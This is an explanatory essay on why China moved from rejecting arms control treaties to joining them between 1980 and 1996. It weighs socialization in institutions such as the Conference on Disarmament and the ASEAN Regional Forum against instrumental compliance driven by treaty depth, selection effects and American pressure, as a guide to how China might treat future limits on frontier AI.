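# Socialization versus instrumental compliance in China's arms control record

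## China's turn toward arms control treaties and the dispute over its causes

Arms control is cooperation between states, usually by treaty, to limit weapons or how states test, trade and use them. In its first three decades, the People's Republic of China built nuclear weapons, denounced the treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union were writing, and joined almost no arms control treaties. This changed after 1980, and by the end of 1996 China had signed all four of the main global treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

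Scholars largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about the causes. Some credit socialization, the process by which taking part in a group leads a newcomer to act as the group's norms require. They think that years of taking part in international institutions changed how Chinese officials thought and what they valued. Others see instrumental compliance, meaning that China keeps a commitment because, and only as long as, it expects to gain more than it loses. The disagreement matters now because governments may one day negotiate binding limits on frontier AI, meaning treaty obligations, with verification, that would cap or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. China's arms control record is some of the best evidence of how it would behave under such limits.

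### From denunciation to membership

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only states with nuclear weapons, began to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Mao Zedong had ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme three years earlier. Nancy Gallagher (2019) writes in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* that leaders in Beijing assumed a ban on tests, without a ban on the weapons, was meant to preserve the three powers' monopoly. They also had no forum in which to object, since the government on Taiwan held China's place in the United Nations until 1971. In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, and China exploded its first nuclear device fourteen months later.

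The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) followed in 1968. It allows five states, including China, to possess nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. China refused to sign, as did France and India, according to UC San Diego's *Brief History of Arms Control Agreements*. Narrow self-interest does not easily explain China's refusal, because the treaty would have put China in the privileged class. China officially objected that the two classes of membership discriminated against developing countries, which it was then seeking to lead. In their first disarmament speech to the UN General Assembly, in 1971, Chinese diplomats called for complete nuclear disarmament and told the two largest nuclear powers to go first.

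China's circumstances changed before its arms control policy did. Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, judged a large war unlikely and turned the country toward economic growth. By Gallagher's figures, military spending fell from 4.6 percent of gross national product in 1978 to 2.1 percent in 1984. China established normal diplomatic relations with Washington in 1979, and its relations with Moscow improved from 1982. In 1980 it took a seat in what is now the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate multilateral arms control treaties. The seat did not bind China to anything, but China had to staff its delegation, so more Chinese specialists had to learn the technical side of arms control and deal regularly with foreign scientists, diplomats and officers.

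Nuclear trade also moved China toward arms control. Talks with the United States on civilian nuclear cooperation began in 1981 and led China to join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984. The IAEA runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to show that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. China also joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984.

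According to *China's New Diplomacy* (Medeiros and Fravel 2003), Chinese leaders still regarded arms control for much of the 1980s as the superpowers' responsibility and as an attempt to limit China's influence. Membership did not immediately change China's exports either. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) records that Chinese firms in the early 1980s sold nuclear equipment without safeguards to would-be nuclear states in three regions, and that China gave direct and extensive help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

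China took the large step of joining the NPT in 1992, and the decision had several possible causes. In June 1991, just after France announced that it would sign, Chinese officials told Washington that they were "seriously considering" it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China May Sign Pact Curbing A-Arms Spread, U.S. Official Says*. Once France joined, China would have been the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside the treaty. China's government was also trying to repair its image after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The United States had made membership a condition for fully carrying out a nuclear cooperation agreement signed in 1985, and China's nuclear industry wanted the technology. Many developing countries had joined during the 1980s, which weakened the old complaint that the treaty was discriminatory. Gallagher adds the cuts that Washington and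 Moscow were making in their own arsenals, and thinks that the commercial benefits would not have been enough without them. The decision therefore gives some support to explanations based on shame, profit, or changed beliefs.

### What joining a treaty commits a state to

A state can join a treaty in two ways. If it joins while the treaty is open for signature, it first signs and then ratifies. Signing shows that the state intends to join and, under the general law of treaties, obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. To ratify, the state completes its domestic approval and formally consents to be bound. A state that joins after the signature period has closed accedes, which is a single act with the same legal force as signature and ratification together. The distinction between signing and ratifying matters for China because it has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban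 Treaty (CTBT) but never ratified it.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | China's act | Delay before China's first formal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Accession, 1984 | 12 years |
| NPT | 1968 | Accession, 1992 | 24 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Signature, 1993; ratification, 1997 | None |
| CTBT | 1996 | Signature, 1996; no ratification | None |

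China's dates in the table match those given by the Carnegie Endowment (2001). China had no part in writing the two treaties it joined late, but it took part in negotiating the two it signed at once. The short delays in the last column may therefore reflect a new respect for treaties, or only a chance to bargain over the text beforehand.

A worse problem with counting memberships is that it gives every treaty the same weight. Bates Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), point out that China had also joined agreements on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, none of which placed real limits on its nuclear arsenal or deployments. In their account, the CTBT was the first multilateral agreement by which China capped its weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was the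 second. On that view, China had given up very little by 1995, even though it had signed nearly every agreement.

Some states do more than join treaties and comply with their terms. Medeiros divides China's path on nonproliferation, the effort to stop weapons and weapons technology from spreading, into five steps: accepting the principles, joining the agreements, complying with them, writing them into domestic institutions, and supporting the wider effort. By the late 1990s, China had moved some way through these steps. Its government issued export control regulations for nuclear and chemical goods, and in 1997 the Foreign Ministry set up a department solely for arms control and disarmament. In 1995, China had also worked to make the NPT permanent, which no treaty obliged it to do. John Holum, the director of the US arms control agency, praised this "very close" collaboration in Beijing,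 according to USINFO's *ACDA Director Holum 10/9 Beijing Press Conference*.

China's conduct improved unevenly. Medeiros found that by the early 2000s its nuclear exports were few, went to safeguarded facilities and consisted of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Missile-related exports had narrowed too, but they still substantially helped programmes in Pakistan and Iran. One possible reason is that the commitments differed in kind. Nuclear exports fell under a treaty with nearly universal membership. Missile exports fell only under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes as "not a treaty, but a set of guidelines". China had promised to abide by it without being a member. Medeiros also reports that Chinese views of the nuclear and missile norms differed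 significantly.

A lapse does not necessarily show bad faith, either. Gallagher writes that in the early reform years the government had told its ministries to set up trading companies and earn their own income, but it lacked the knowledge, legal authority and motivation to control what those companies sold abroad. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a state is unable to control its exporters or unwilling to.

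### Whose standard of compliance?

Much of the argument over whether China honors its arms control commitments is about which standard to apply. Wendy Frieman's *China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation* (2004) examined China's participation in these regimes from 1985 to 2001 and separated American expectations of China from international standards. Frieman judged China's performance acceptable by international standards, although it did not always meet American expectations.

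China's nuclear trade in the 1990s shows the difference between complying with the NPT and meeting American demands. In early 1996 American officials learned that a Chinese entity had sold ring magnets, a component of uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani enrichment programme that was not under safeguards. The sale raised a question of compliance with the NPT, which restricts the supply of specially designed nuclear equipment to facilities outside safeguards. Washington froze Export-Import Bank loans for China for three months while the two governments worked out a settlement. But American negotiators also wanted China to curtail its cooperation with Iran's nuclear programme, which was under safeguards. The NPT permits such cooperation, so China could have continued it without breaking the treaty. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official, acknowledged in his testimony, *Einhorn Statement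 on Nuclear Cooperation with China*, that American goals in some cases exceeded even what US law required.

Medeiros notes that disputes between Washington and Beijing often arose from the requirements of American law rather than from international opposition, and the two governments handled compliance questions almost entirely between themselves. Washington imposed sanctions on China six times over weapons-related exports, but the number of sanctions is a poor measure of how many times China violated treaties.

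Frieman's distinction is limited because the international standard sometimes required little. The NPT does not require members to adopt export control regulations, barely defines compliance, and has no explicit means of enforcement, so meeting its standard is weak evidence either way. Some promises also fall between treaty obligations and American wishes. China made a number of bilateral pledges to the United States on exports, and Medeiros found that Chinese officials and specialists widely regarded some of them as political commitments tied to the state of relations with Washington. Breaking such a pledge does not breach a treaty, but it seems fair to count it when assessing how China treats commitments that have become inconvenient.

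### Two explanations of one record

The socialization reading focuses on the diplomats China sent to Geneva and other forums. In *Social States*, the leading statement of this view, Alastair Iain Johnston (2007) concluded that Chinese officials accepted more cooperative and more self-constraining commitments because of their increasing social interactions in security institutions. They may have copied other delegations, sought standing, or been persuaded. On any of these accounts, China would have promised less if it had had the same interests but sent fewer diplomats. The growth of a Chinese community of arms control specialists fits this view well, as does the change in official language. China had once rejected the NPT as discriminatory, but by about 2000 it was describing the treaty as a "solid legal foundation" for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, in a text reproduced as the Nautilus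 Institute's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

On the instrumental reading, China joined arms control treaties because its circumstances changed, while its way of reasoning stayed the same. Because it needed foreign capital, technology and markets, it had more to gain from a good reputation and more to lose from sanctions. Medeiros and Fravel describe a China that embraced international institutions "as a means to promote its national interests". Medeiros's own study gives the largest role to American incentives and penalties, although he allows that China's acceptance of particular norms affected how well they worked. Defenders of this reading add that a good compliance record proves little if states join only the treaties they already mean to keep. They can also cite the arms control chapter of China's 1998 defence white paper, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists as *Arms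 Control and Disarmament*, which still attacked the existing export control arrangements as "discriminatory and exclusive". China thus kept its old language for arrangements that constrained its trade and gave it little say, but dropped it for a treaty that recognizes China as a nuclear power.

Gallagher argues that asking whether China follows its interests or its distinctive strategic culture poses a false dichotomy, because leaders use the ideas they already hold to work out what their interests are. In her account, China turned toward arms control treaties when its leaders believed that the other nuclear powers were coming closer to Chinese ideas, not because China had learned to think about arms control as Americans do. This is a serious objection to any simple version of socialization, but she also writes that IAEA meetings "socialized" Chinese nuclear industry leaders about accepted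 practice on export controls. Socialization may have influenced the specialists but had little effect on the leaders who made the final decisions.

The socialization and instrumental readings mostly predict the same behaviour for the years up to 1996, because China's exposure to institutions grew at the same time as its stake in trade and reputation. The timeline therefore cannot show which reading is right. Their predictions differ when a commitment begins to harm the state's interests. If officials have come to see a norm as right, they should defend it despite some harm to those interests, and continue to do so after the original rewards have gone. If they have complied only for the benefits, compliance should weaken once a rival pulls ahead or cheating becomes hard to detect. In *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, Johnston (2003) examined the broader question of whether China would continue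 to comply with international norms or turn to challenging American dominance, and found that its behaviour leaned toward the status quo in some cases.

The two readings also lead to different advice for treaty designers. If the socialization reading is right, Chinese officials and scientists should be brought into talks early, even talks that produce little, because taking part may change what they later accept. Under the instrumental reading, the time spent on early talks is mostly wasted unless the treaty itself makes cheating visible and staying in worthwhile. Limits on frontier AI would probably require more of China than most of the agreements it signed in the 1980s and 1990s, so the most relevant cases are those in which keeping a promise would have required China to give up something it valued.

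## How international institutions may have socialized China

Scholars of international relations usually explain cooperation inside an institution by what happens between or within states. Other members may use rewards and punishments to make cooperation serve a state's interests, or membership may strengthen one domestic group against its rivals, allowing it to change the policy. Neither explanation requires anyone to change their mind. Johnston thinks that people sometimes do, and that the people officials deal with in an institution can influence their conduct even without rewards or threats. In *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001), he argues that this possibility has been neglected partly because changes in interests and preferences are hard to observe. The title of his earlier article, *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), raises the same question about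 Chinese arms control policy: did officials adopt new beliefs and aims, or did they pursue their old aims by new means?

China is a good case for studying whether institutions socialize states. In his chapter *Socialization in International Institutions* (2003), Johnston describes socialization as happening mostly to novices, and China was as close to a novice as any major power. It had started from a lower level of participation than the others and then joined institutions faster. Its leaders also held to realpolitik, the belief that in a hostile world a state can rely only on its own power. If Chinese officials joined an institution that promoted the opposite belief and came to share it, although nobody had bribed or threatened China, socialization would be a plausible cause. Such a change would be easier to detect because China was inexperienced, but less likely to happen because its leaders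 believed in realpolitik.

### Mimicking, social influence and persuasion

Johnston distinguishes three mechanisms. One is mimicking, in which newcomers copy what other members do in order to function in an unfamiliar institution, without anyone convincing or rewarding them. It affects inexperienced delegates and the ministries that support them, and it should be strongest when they know least about how the institution works. They mostly copy procedures, such as how to write a proposal or staff a delegation. Johnston regards mimicking as only loosely related to socialization, because it results from uncertainty rather than social pressure. But a copied practice can become a habit through repetition, and it can also set a precedent that officials who care about their image hesitate to break.

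Social influence means conforming to gain status and approval or to avoid shame, while private beliefs stay the same. Praise and criticism work only when an official identifies to some degree with the audience giving them. Johnston uses this mechanism to explain why China signed the nuclear test ban and accepted new landmine rules in 1996. Refusing is harder in a body that works by consensus than in one that votes, where a state can lose and put its objection on record. Under consensus, a lone objector holds up everyone else and appears to be attacking the institution itself.

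Social influence resembles instrumental compliance because officials who respond to it are still calculating what they stand to gain. Supposedly, they want standing for its own sake rather than for its material benefits. David Ambrosetti (2010), in a review of *Social States*, doubts that anyone can separate the two motives. He argues that political elites turn a good reputation into material resources, and that widespread international disapproval may itself reflect the power of the states that organized it. His objection has force because, without a case in which approval brought no foreseeable material return, the evidence for social influence will usually fit an instrumental explanation as well.

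Persuasion means conforming to a norm because one has come to believe that it is right or that its factual claims are true. Johnston takes his account from social psychology. An official may think hard about unfamiliar evidence and find it convincing, or may accept an argument because of who makes it, since people tend to believe those they like or whose expertise they respect. Repeated contact helps in both cases because it brings new information and familiarity usually increases liking. Existing beliefs about potential enemies are especially hard to change when they form part of a consistent outlook.

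Johnston infers from this research which institutions should be most persuasive. They are small, and some of their members are recognized as authorities. They decide by consensus and exist more to discuss problems than to divide gains. Their delegates also have some freedom from their governments, either because the subject is technical or because leaders at home pay little attention to it. That last condition is a problem for the theory, because the officials who are easiest to persuade will often be the ones whose work their leaders care about least.

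### Learning the trade in Geneva

When China took its seat in the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, its diplomats had little experience of negotiating arms control treaties. According to Ambrosetti's summary of the book's chapter on mimicking, they copied other delegations' routines, including the preparation of working papers, and replaced some of their political speechmaking with technical argument. The Foreign Ministry adopted some of the other members' forms of organization, and a group of arms control specialists formed within it.

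The specialists had rivals in the army and the nuclear weapons complex. But the growing speed and complexity of the negotiations gave the specialists the chance and the technical resources to take the lead in coordinating policy among ministries. Many officials now had a stake in arms control, and the bureaucracy had its own reason to stay in the Conference.

This copying did not require anyone to believe in disarmament, so the episode is persuasive as an account of mimicking but weak as evidence of changed values. A government that wanted only to protect its weapons would also need people who could read a draft treaty and respond in the same terms. Johnston suggests that the copying had consequences Beijing had not planned. Ambrosetti regrets that the account stops soon after demonstrating the copying, because what the specialists later did with their position matters more for China's policy.

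Gill and Medeiros describe this community in the late 1990s. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led by Ambassador Sha Zukang, had three divisions covering nuclear issues, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles and conventional arms. A fourth did research and for a time also followed security in Southeast Asia. The ministry created and then enlarged the department while cutting staff elsewhere. Specialists in different agencies had begun to form like-minded groups and were more willing than before to take advice from outsiders, including foreigners.

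Foreign contacts reached the weapons laboratories too. American and Chinese officials began discussing arms control in the early 1980s, as Medeiros (2001) recounts in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, and scientists later joined in. In 1997, for instance, Stanford University's arms control centre published a study by the physicist Sun Xiangli of what a test ban would mean for Chinese security. Sun worked in the arms control research division of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which belongs to China's nuclear weapons complex.

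More expertise did not necessarily mean more sympathy for arms control, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was also training specialists. In 1998 its new General Armaments Department took over the arms control division of the commission that had run the defence industries, and staffed it entirely with military personnel. Gill and Medeiros expected the large number of specialists connected with the PLA to preserve the military's influence. A larger arms control community could therefore improve the arguments against restraint as well as those for it.

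### From scepticism to "mutual security"

Johnston's main evidence for persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF). The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) launched it in 1994 as an annual security meeting of Asia-Pacific foreign ministers. It was based on common security, the belief that a state gains more safety by reassuring its neighbours than by outarming them. The ARF met most of Johnston's conditions for persuasion. It had only 22 members, worked by consensus, and could not reward or punish anyone. A division of perhaps eight or ten overworked officers in the Asia Department of China's Foreign Ministry handled the forum, and the PLA was not yet fully involved.

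Before China joined multilateral security forums, it expressed scepticism about them in public statements and internal papers. Chinese writers expected the United States or Japan to dominate the forums, and feared that China would be outnumbered in disputes it preferred to settle with one neighbour at a time. A senior Chinese analyst also told Johnston that before taking part, China did not know what its interests were on matters such as military transparency, because nobody had ever had to do the research.

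Johnston then traces how China's vocabulary changed. At the first ARF meeting in 1994, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen spoke of sovereignty and peaceful coexistence without using the language of common security. In November 1996 Shi Chunlai, a former ambassador, used the term "common security" at a workshop in Paris, apparently the first authoritative Chinese participant to do so. Early in 1997, at a small seminar with Canadian specialists, Chinese officials and analysts tried out their own version, "mutual security", which one of them said meant that for you to be secure, your neighbour had to be secure. An official Chinese paper for the ARF adopted "mutual security" that November, and Qian endorsed it in December.

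The officials also linked the new term to an existing agreement. In 1996 China, Russia and three Central Asian states had signed a treaty that limited military exercises near their borders and provided for observers. The Soviet Union had first proposed such measures to China, using its agreements with Western Europe as a template, and Chinese negotiators had initially needed the terms explained to them. Early Chinese writing on the ARF had tended to reject the European model for Asia, but by 1997 Chinese officials were offering a treaty derived from that model as an example to the region.

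Diplomats' conduct out of Beijing's view is stronger evidence of socialization than their vocabulary, because a government can easily adopt agreeable words. A senior Canadian official said that Chinese delegates apparently left out of their reports home other delegations' suggestions that the ARF might copy Europe's security conference, which also dealt with human rights. Other Canadian diplomats said that Chinese officials sometimes helped them word proposals to make them acceptable to Beijing. Several foreign diplomats in Beijing concluded that these officials wanted to tie China gradually into regional institutions until its leaders could not easily withdraw.

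This conduct is hard to explain as a performance ordered from above. It might still reflect ambition, since officials who run a forum gain when the forum grows. Johnston himself found that the Asia Department was guarding the ARF against the ministry's arms control department, which one official said "had a big appetite". Conviction and career interest would both have led officials to act this way, and the anecdotes cannot show which counted for more.

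Johnston also lists things that China came to accept in the ARF after first resisting them.

| Issue | China's early position | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups between annual meetings | Objected in 1994 | Accepted them in 1995 and co-chaired a meeting in 1997 |
| South China Sea | Wanted only bilateral talks | Let the forum take up the issue from 1995 |
| Exchanges of military information | Held that weak states should disclose less than strong ones | Published policy papers in 1995 and 1998 and hosted several exchanges |
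| Preventive diplomacy, such as mediation by the forum's chair | Opposed it | Submitted its own paper in 2000, and tried to keep Taiwan and its territorial disputes out of reach |

### Whether the officials meant it

Johnston found that the Chinese officials who talked most about mutual security tended to be less hostile to American alliances in Asia. Many people in the US government thought this talk was deceptive and meant to discredit the alliances, in which case its keenest advocates should have been the most hostile to them. The keenest advocates were Foreign Ministry specialists and relatively pro-American analysts, and some of them thought the alliance with Japan might restrain Japanese rearmament. The strongest opponents of that alliance were in the PLA. They had drafted China's proposals against American military exercises and surveillance in 1995 and 1996, before the talk of mutual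 security began.

This is good evidence that the first advocates were sincere, but it does not show that the leadership backed them for the same reasons. Johnston accepts that hardliners later used the vocabulary against the alliances. Ambrosetti thinks Johnston never rules out the realist alternative, in which China's leaders wanted a counterweight to American pressure and found one in the ARF. The leaders could have pursued that aim effectively through sincere diplomats.

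Material incentives are easier to dismiss as an explanation. The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) had none to offer. The United States, the most likely source of rewards or threats, was ambivalent about the forum and did not link China's participation to anything else.

Johnston takes more seriously the possibility that Chinese officials simply learned that the ARF was harmless and kept all their old aims. He replies that people interpret information through the beliefs they already hold. As the forum took up more sensitive subjects, officials who still believed in realpolitik should have become more alarmed, but the small group that dealt with it became more relaxed. This reply depends on how intrusive the ARF became, and it seems not to have become very intrusive. Its military measures were voluntary, and in 2001 its members still disagreed about almost every part of preventive diplomacy, so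 even officials committed to realpolitik could have accepted all of it.

The evidence has other limits. Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews for the book with Chinese officials and foreign practitioners, but Mark Olson, in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (2012), points out that they were anonymous and date from 1996 to 2001, and that secrecy surrounds Chinese security policy. Olson also notes that the book covers only the socialization of the Chinese side and leaves open how the other participants changed. Johnston could not compare the ARF with a range of similar institutions because East Asia had hardly any, so he presents the case as a test of whether persuasion is plausible. He still holds the broader claim, and in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2021) he disputes the view, now common in Washington, that American engagement failed to change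 what China wanted.

### From diplomats to state policy

Even if all these officials were sincerely persuaded, China's policy need not have changed. In a largely admiring review of *Social States*, Rosemary Foot stresses that the book is about individuals and groups inside institutions, not the socialization of states. Johnston writes in a note to his chapter that he is "not, repeat not, claiming" that the state called China was socialized. He also admits that he does not examine how the persuaded diplomats dealt with the rest of the government.

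Johnston suggests how supporters of the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) might have prevailed in China's internal debates. New official language can make it safe to hold a position that was once disloyal. Before China joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in the early 1980s, its leaders had to revise the Leninist doctrine that war was inevitable, because opponents of joining could otherwise have cited Mao. The revision took away the opponents' best argument, though it did not cause China to join. In Johnston's view, the talk of mutual security worked similarly. It gave the ARF's supporters a respectable case to make at home, made purely unilateral policies harder to propose, and exposed China to embarrassment when its conduct contradicted its words.

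The diplomats thought they still had people to persuade. In 1998 the Asia Department decided it needed better arguments and had the ministry commission a study from a specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, partly to supply arguments that might win over others in the policy process, particularly the PLA. The study, which the ministry received that December, cited China's own behaviour as one reason its neighbours feared its rise and recommended a more active role in the ARF.

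China's defence white papers show that diplomats influenced policy, up to a point. The ARF had encouraged its members to publish statements of defence policy. China issued a paper on arms control in November 1995, three months after the ARF repeated the request at a meeting. Foreign governments received it better than many Chinese officials had expected, and diplomats began to call for a fuller one. A Foreign Ministry official told Gill and Medeiros that China's participation in the ARF directly prompted the second paper. Its drafters studied other countries' white papers and, according to Johnston, rejected some Southeast Asian examples as too thin. They finished in time for the ARF's meeting in July 1998.

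Mimicking and a wish for approval explain this sequence well, and the PLA itself led the drafting. But the 1998 paper contained little that China had not already published. In the same period, China stopped reporting its arms trade to a voluntary United Nations register to protest an American entry that listed sales to Taiwan. Although Chinese officials had become used to practicing transparency, the government dropped it when it conflicted with something more important.

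The diplomats' freedom also depended on who was present. China had proposed that states invite observers to joint military exercises, which the United States and its allies held and China did not. The ministry's chief ARF official privately told Canadian diplomats that China might drop the idea. But at the relevant meeting in Beijing in March 1997, with a large PLA contingent in the room, the Chinese chair insisted on it despite broad opposition, though the official's private views had presumably not changed in the few months between.

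When money or weapons were at stake, diplomats sometimes had no say. In 1988 China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, approved such deals in secret. Gill and Medeiros cite two accounts of the Foreign Ministry's role in the sale. In one, the ministry opposed it. In the other, the ministry supported the sale but asked for changes to limit the damage to relations with Washington and Moscow, and senior officials overruled it. A large arms exporter under the PLA answered such complaints by saying that raising funds for China's modernization came before foreign affairs.

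Gill and Medeiros caution that the PLA's companies were much more independent in the 1980s than a decade later, and that decision-making had since become more formal. The ministry won some arguments in the 1990s, including the one over the test ban. On the public record, though, it won that one by appealing to China's national interests, and the leaders who agreed showed no sign of adopting the idea of cooperative security. The ministry's gains were also easy to reverse. In 1998, a year after the arms control department opened, a reorganization of the defence industries appears to have reduced the ministry's role in reviewing missile exports.

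## The realist reading: China keeps the promises that cost it little

Chinese diplomats who had been persuaded of the value of arms control often lost policy disputes when money or weapons were at stake, so their change of mind cannot by itself explain why China has kept many of its arms control promises. The usual alternative, called realist, is that keeping the promises required little sacrifice, or that breaking them would have hurt China more. This explanation combines separate claims about what treaties require, which states join them, what the United States offered and threatened, and how a weak but rising country protects itself. People tend to treat it as a single argument, but any of these claims could be true while the others were false.

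Realists in international relations hold that no authority above states protects them, so each must look after its own security. They therefore pay close attention to relative gains, meaning what a state wins or loses compared with its rivals. Many scholars who explain compliance by self-interest assume only that governments weigh costs against benefits. This weaker assumption allows for a treaty that makes every member better off and that the members can enforce. Among the scholars whose work supports the instrumental reading of China's record, Avery Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania is the clearest realist. Most of the others need only the weaker assumption.

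### Shallow agreements are easy to keep

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states comply with most treaties even though violators face little punishment. They blamed violations on vague texts, weak governments and unforeseen social or economic change, and recommended helping violators instead of punishing them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought the advice dangerous. In their view, compliance is high mainly because most treaties are shallow. A treaty's depth is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise have done.

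They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who attends concerts after her district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears few wrong notes and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect members to break.

Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 units a year to each of two states, and a state that cheats gains an extra 15 before the other responds. If the other state then suspends the treaty for one year, the cheater loses 10 and still comes out 5 ahead. If the suspension lasts two years, the cheater loses 20, which is more than it gained. A deeper treaty might be worth 20 a year to each side, but because each side is holding back more, the gain from cheating could rise to 70. The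 suspension would then have to last four years to deter cheating.

Downs and colleagues modeled two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement and that value next year's gains 5 percent less than this year's. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot deter cheating if the cut is more than 37.19 percent, because states give little weight to distant losses compared with immediate gains. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but some limit exists whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

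The history of arms control supports this argument fairly well. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. SALT II would have allowed them to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s required much more of its members, and they broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

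The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race fit this argument less well. They made deep cuts without provisions for punishment, and Downs and colleagues admit that they have "no easy answer" to these cases. They suggest that the treaties may have been shallower than they looked, since the Soviet system was collapsing and nobody knows what it would have built without them. That may be right, but the same uncertainty makes a treaty's depth hard to measure.

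Much of China's early record looks shallow by this standard, including its membership of the NPT, which did not limit its own arsenal. China complied least well on missile exports, where its aerospace companies stood to lose money and Pakistan wanted to buy. But the argument about depth applies to every state, so it is not evidence that China is less trustworthy than others. Downs and colleagues are also not realists. They reason from game theory, mention "naive realists" with some scorn, and believe that states can cooperate deeply if they are willing to accept the burden of enforcement.

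### Whether treaties screen their members

States may comply with a treaty at a high rate because it requires little change from those that join, even if it would require much more from most other states. Scholars call this a selection effect. The best-known dispute about it concerns the International Monetary Fund, whose members can accept a rule, Article VIII, against restricting payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found that states that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) pointed out that these states may already have been the least inclined to restrict payments. She used a statistical method meant to account for conditions that lead governments to sign but do not appear in any data set, and concluded that the rule screened states more than it constrained them.

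Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, just as a gym attracts people who already like exercise and may still make them exercise more. Evidence of screening therefore does not rule out constraint. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors are distributed, and found that selection explained little of the gap between von Stein's results and Simmons's. In a later review of research on treaty compliance, Simmons called the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect".

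Nobody can run such a test on China's arms control record, which covers one state and a handful of treaties, but the timing of changes in China's conduct still provides some evidence. If screening were the whole explanation, a state's conduct would improve before it joined a treaty and change little afterwards. China's 24-year wait to join the NPT looks like screening. But after it joined, its nuclear companies kept pursuing business with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan, and the government tightened its limits only later in the 1990s. China was evidently not ready to comply fully when it joined. The treaty itself may not have caused the later changes, because Washington was pressing for them too.

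### American rewards and penalties

Evan Medeiros made the most detailed case that American pressure mattered, first in a 2002 study and later in the book *Reluctant Restraint*. He interviewed more than 40 Chinese officials and specialists and more than 30 Americans, and read years of newspapers from China's nuclear and aerospace industries. He divided the two decades after 1980 into periods and compared the rewards and penalties Washington used in each with the changes in Chinese policy. He called American influence "major" when a change probably would not have happened without it, and "supportive" when it sped up or deepened a change already under way.

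| American influence, according to Medeiros | Examples |
|---|---|
| None | Joining the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Supportive | Joining the IAEA; the 1996 pledge to stop helping nuclear facilities outside safeguards; export control regulations |
| Major | Pledges to limit missile exports; the 1997 ban on nuclear cooperation with Iran; the ban on selling Iran two types of cruise missile |

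The missile pledges are his strongest evidence. Chinese leaders did not regard the Missile Technology Control Regime as an international norm, and the aerospace industry profited from exports. Beijing also used missile sales to help Pakistan and to pressure Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. Almost every domestic consideration weighed against limits, but China still accepted some, always in negotiations with the United States and often after sanctions. This is hard to explain without American pressure. But that pressure did less to make China keep its pledges, which it read narrowly while it continued to export.

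The Iran pledge complicates the idea that China makes only promises that require little sacrifice. China gave up nuclear cooperation with Iran that the NPT allowed. At the time, its leaders wanted better relations with Washington and hoped to activate the dormant 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. A promise that requires a large sacrifice can still be worthwhile if another state offers enough in return.

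American policy could also make China less cooperative. Medeiros found that US plans for missile defence, which threatened to weaken China's small nuclear force, led Beijing to go back on some bilateral pledges and lose interest in new arms control talks. One would expect this if China's compliance depended on what it got in return.

Medeiros acknowledges that he could not test whether more pressure produced more change, because the records that would show exactly what Washington offered and threatened are classified. Several of the changes probably had more than one cause. He also warns that interviewees can be self-serving and remember selectively, and American negotiators had an obvious reason to think their diplomacy had worked.

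Medeiros gives norms an important place, so he isn't a realist either. He calls China's acceptance of a norm "fundamental to sustained change", and he finds that China's restraint was more reliable on nuclear exports, where acceptance had grown, than on missiles. This doesn't clearly support the socialization reading, because he judges acceptance from Chinese writings, official statements and positions on treaties, and says that it reflects the leaders' view of how much a commitment serves China's interests. By that measure, an official who merely thought the NPT useful to China would count as having accepted the norm.

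Medeiros's account of China's specialists gives more support to the socialization reading. He thinks taking part in multilateral negotiations did the most to create China's arms control community, but he also credits the United States. Pan Zhenqiang, a military scholar, spent a year at Stanford in the early 1980s and then brought arms control into the research of his institute at China's National Defence University. Several aerospace organizations began to study missile proliferation only after American sanctions and China's first missile pledges. As the community grew, its members explained to others in the government how nonproliferation norms served China's security, and acceptance of the norms spread.

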